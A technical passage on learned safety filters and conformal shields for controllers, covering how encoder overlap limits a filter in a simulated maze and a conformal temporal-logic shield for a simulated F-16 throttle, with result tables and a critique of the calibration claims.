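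Suppose 30 of the cart's 100 safe transitions share a cell with an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all 30 to avoid accepting any unsafe transitions. If it refuses only the cells that contain an unsafe transition, it refuses no other safe ones. The overlap, here 30%, is therefore the smallest share of safe transitions the filter can refuse while accepting no unsafe ones.

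The overlap depends on cell size. If each transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so comparisons make sense only at the same resolution. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within a cell, so the overlap measures the encoder and is not a limit on every filter.

Mootz and colleagues tested three encoders in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball past a block that appears only in the camera image. For each encoder, they trained a classifier and calibrated it on unsafe actions, aiming to accept at most 2% of them. The calibration method is the same as for a warning system with a bounded rate of missed failures.

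| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Accepted actions among those unsafe because of the block | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model, no safety labels | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model, trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder, trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of unsafe actions overall, as intended. But the rate was 15% for actions that were unsafe because of the block, since the first encoder barely represented the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the first encoder never distinguished the two scenes, while the filter on the separate encoder did in 86% of pairs.

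Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but 37% of episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. With the separate encoder, these figures fell to 6% and 1%. With the other two filters, at most 1% of episodes ended in contact with a wall, largely because those filters stopped the ball so often.

With a second encoder, a monitor could also measure prediction error in a space that represents the block, though the encoder would need its own dynamics model. The experiment covers one maze and one world model, and the calibration used random actions rather than those the planner proposes.

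### A temporal-logic shield for an aircraft engine

A shield can also apply the conformal margin to a temporal-logic requirement. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, do this for the throttle of a simulated F-16. A reinforcement-learning policy must bring the aircraft to a commanded airspeed, and the requirement is to stay within 5% of that speed for the last ten seconds of a one-minute run.

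The shield uses a linear model to predict the next airspeed from the current airspeed, engine power and throttle. A conformal threshold with a 30% target miss rate gives an interval around the prediction. For each throttle setting within reach, the shield iterates the model six steps (0.6 seconds) ahead and computes the worst robustness, where robustness is the margin by which the requirement holds. It applies the least restrictive setting with positive robustness, or the one with the highest robustness if none is positive.

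Beirami and Islam compared this shield with the policy alone and with a simpler shield that only limits how fast the throttle can change. They ran each controller 20 times in each of four scenarios. The disturbances grew from one scenario to the next, and the requirement became stricter.

| Scenario | Tolerance | Policy alone | Rate limiter | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
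| Mild | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate | 3% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong | 2% | 60% | 75% | 95% |

In the strong scenario, the aerodynamic model changed, the throttle had a cap, the sensors were noisy, throttle commands took effect late, and the commanded speed jumped during the run. The conformal shield met the requirement in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 15 for the rate limiter and 12 for the policy alone. If the shield were no better than the policy alone, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The same figure for the comparison with the rate limiter is 9%, so the benefit of the conformal calculation over simple smoothing is less certain. The extra caution also slowed the response. After the commanded speed changed from 500 to 450 ft/s, the aircraft settled in 6.3 seconds with the conformal shield, 4.7 with the rate limiter and 2.3 without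 a shield.

The calibration doesn't support Beirami and Islam's interpretation of the 95% as a strong probabilistic guarantee under distribution shift. The threshold allows a miss on 30% of steps, so if misses were independent, six predictions in a row would all stay within their intervals only 12% of the time. The threshold was also calibrated on runs of the unshielded policy under nominal conditions, and it stays fixed when the aerodynamics change and the shield starts to alter the throttle. The success rates are therefore evidence from a simulation, and the conformal threshold serves as a tuned safety margin.
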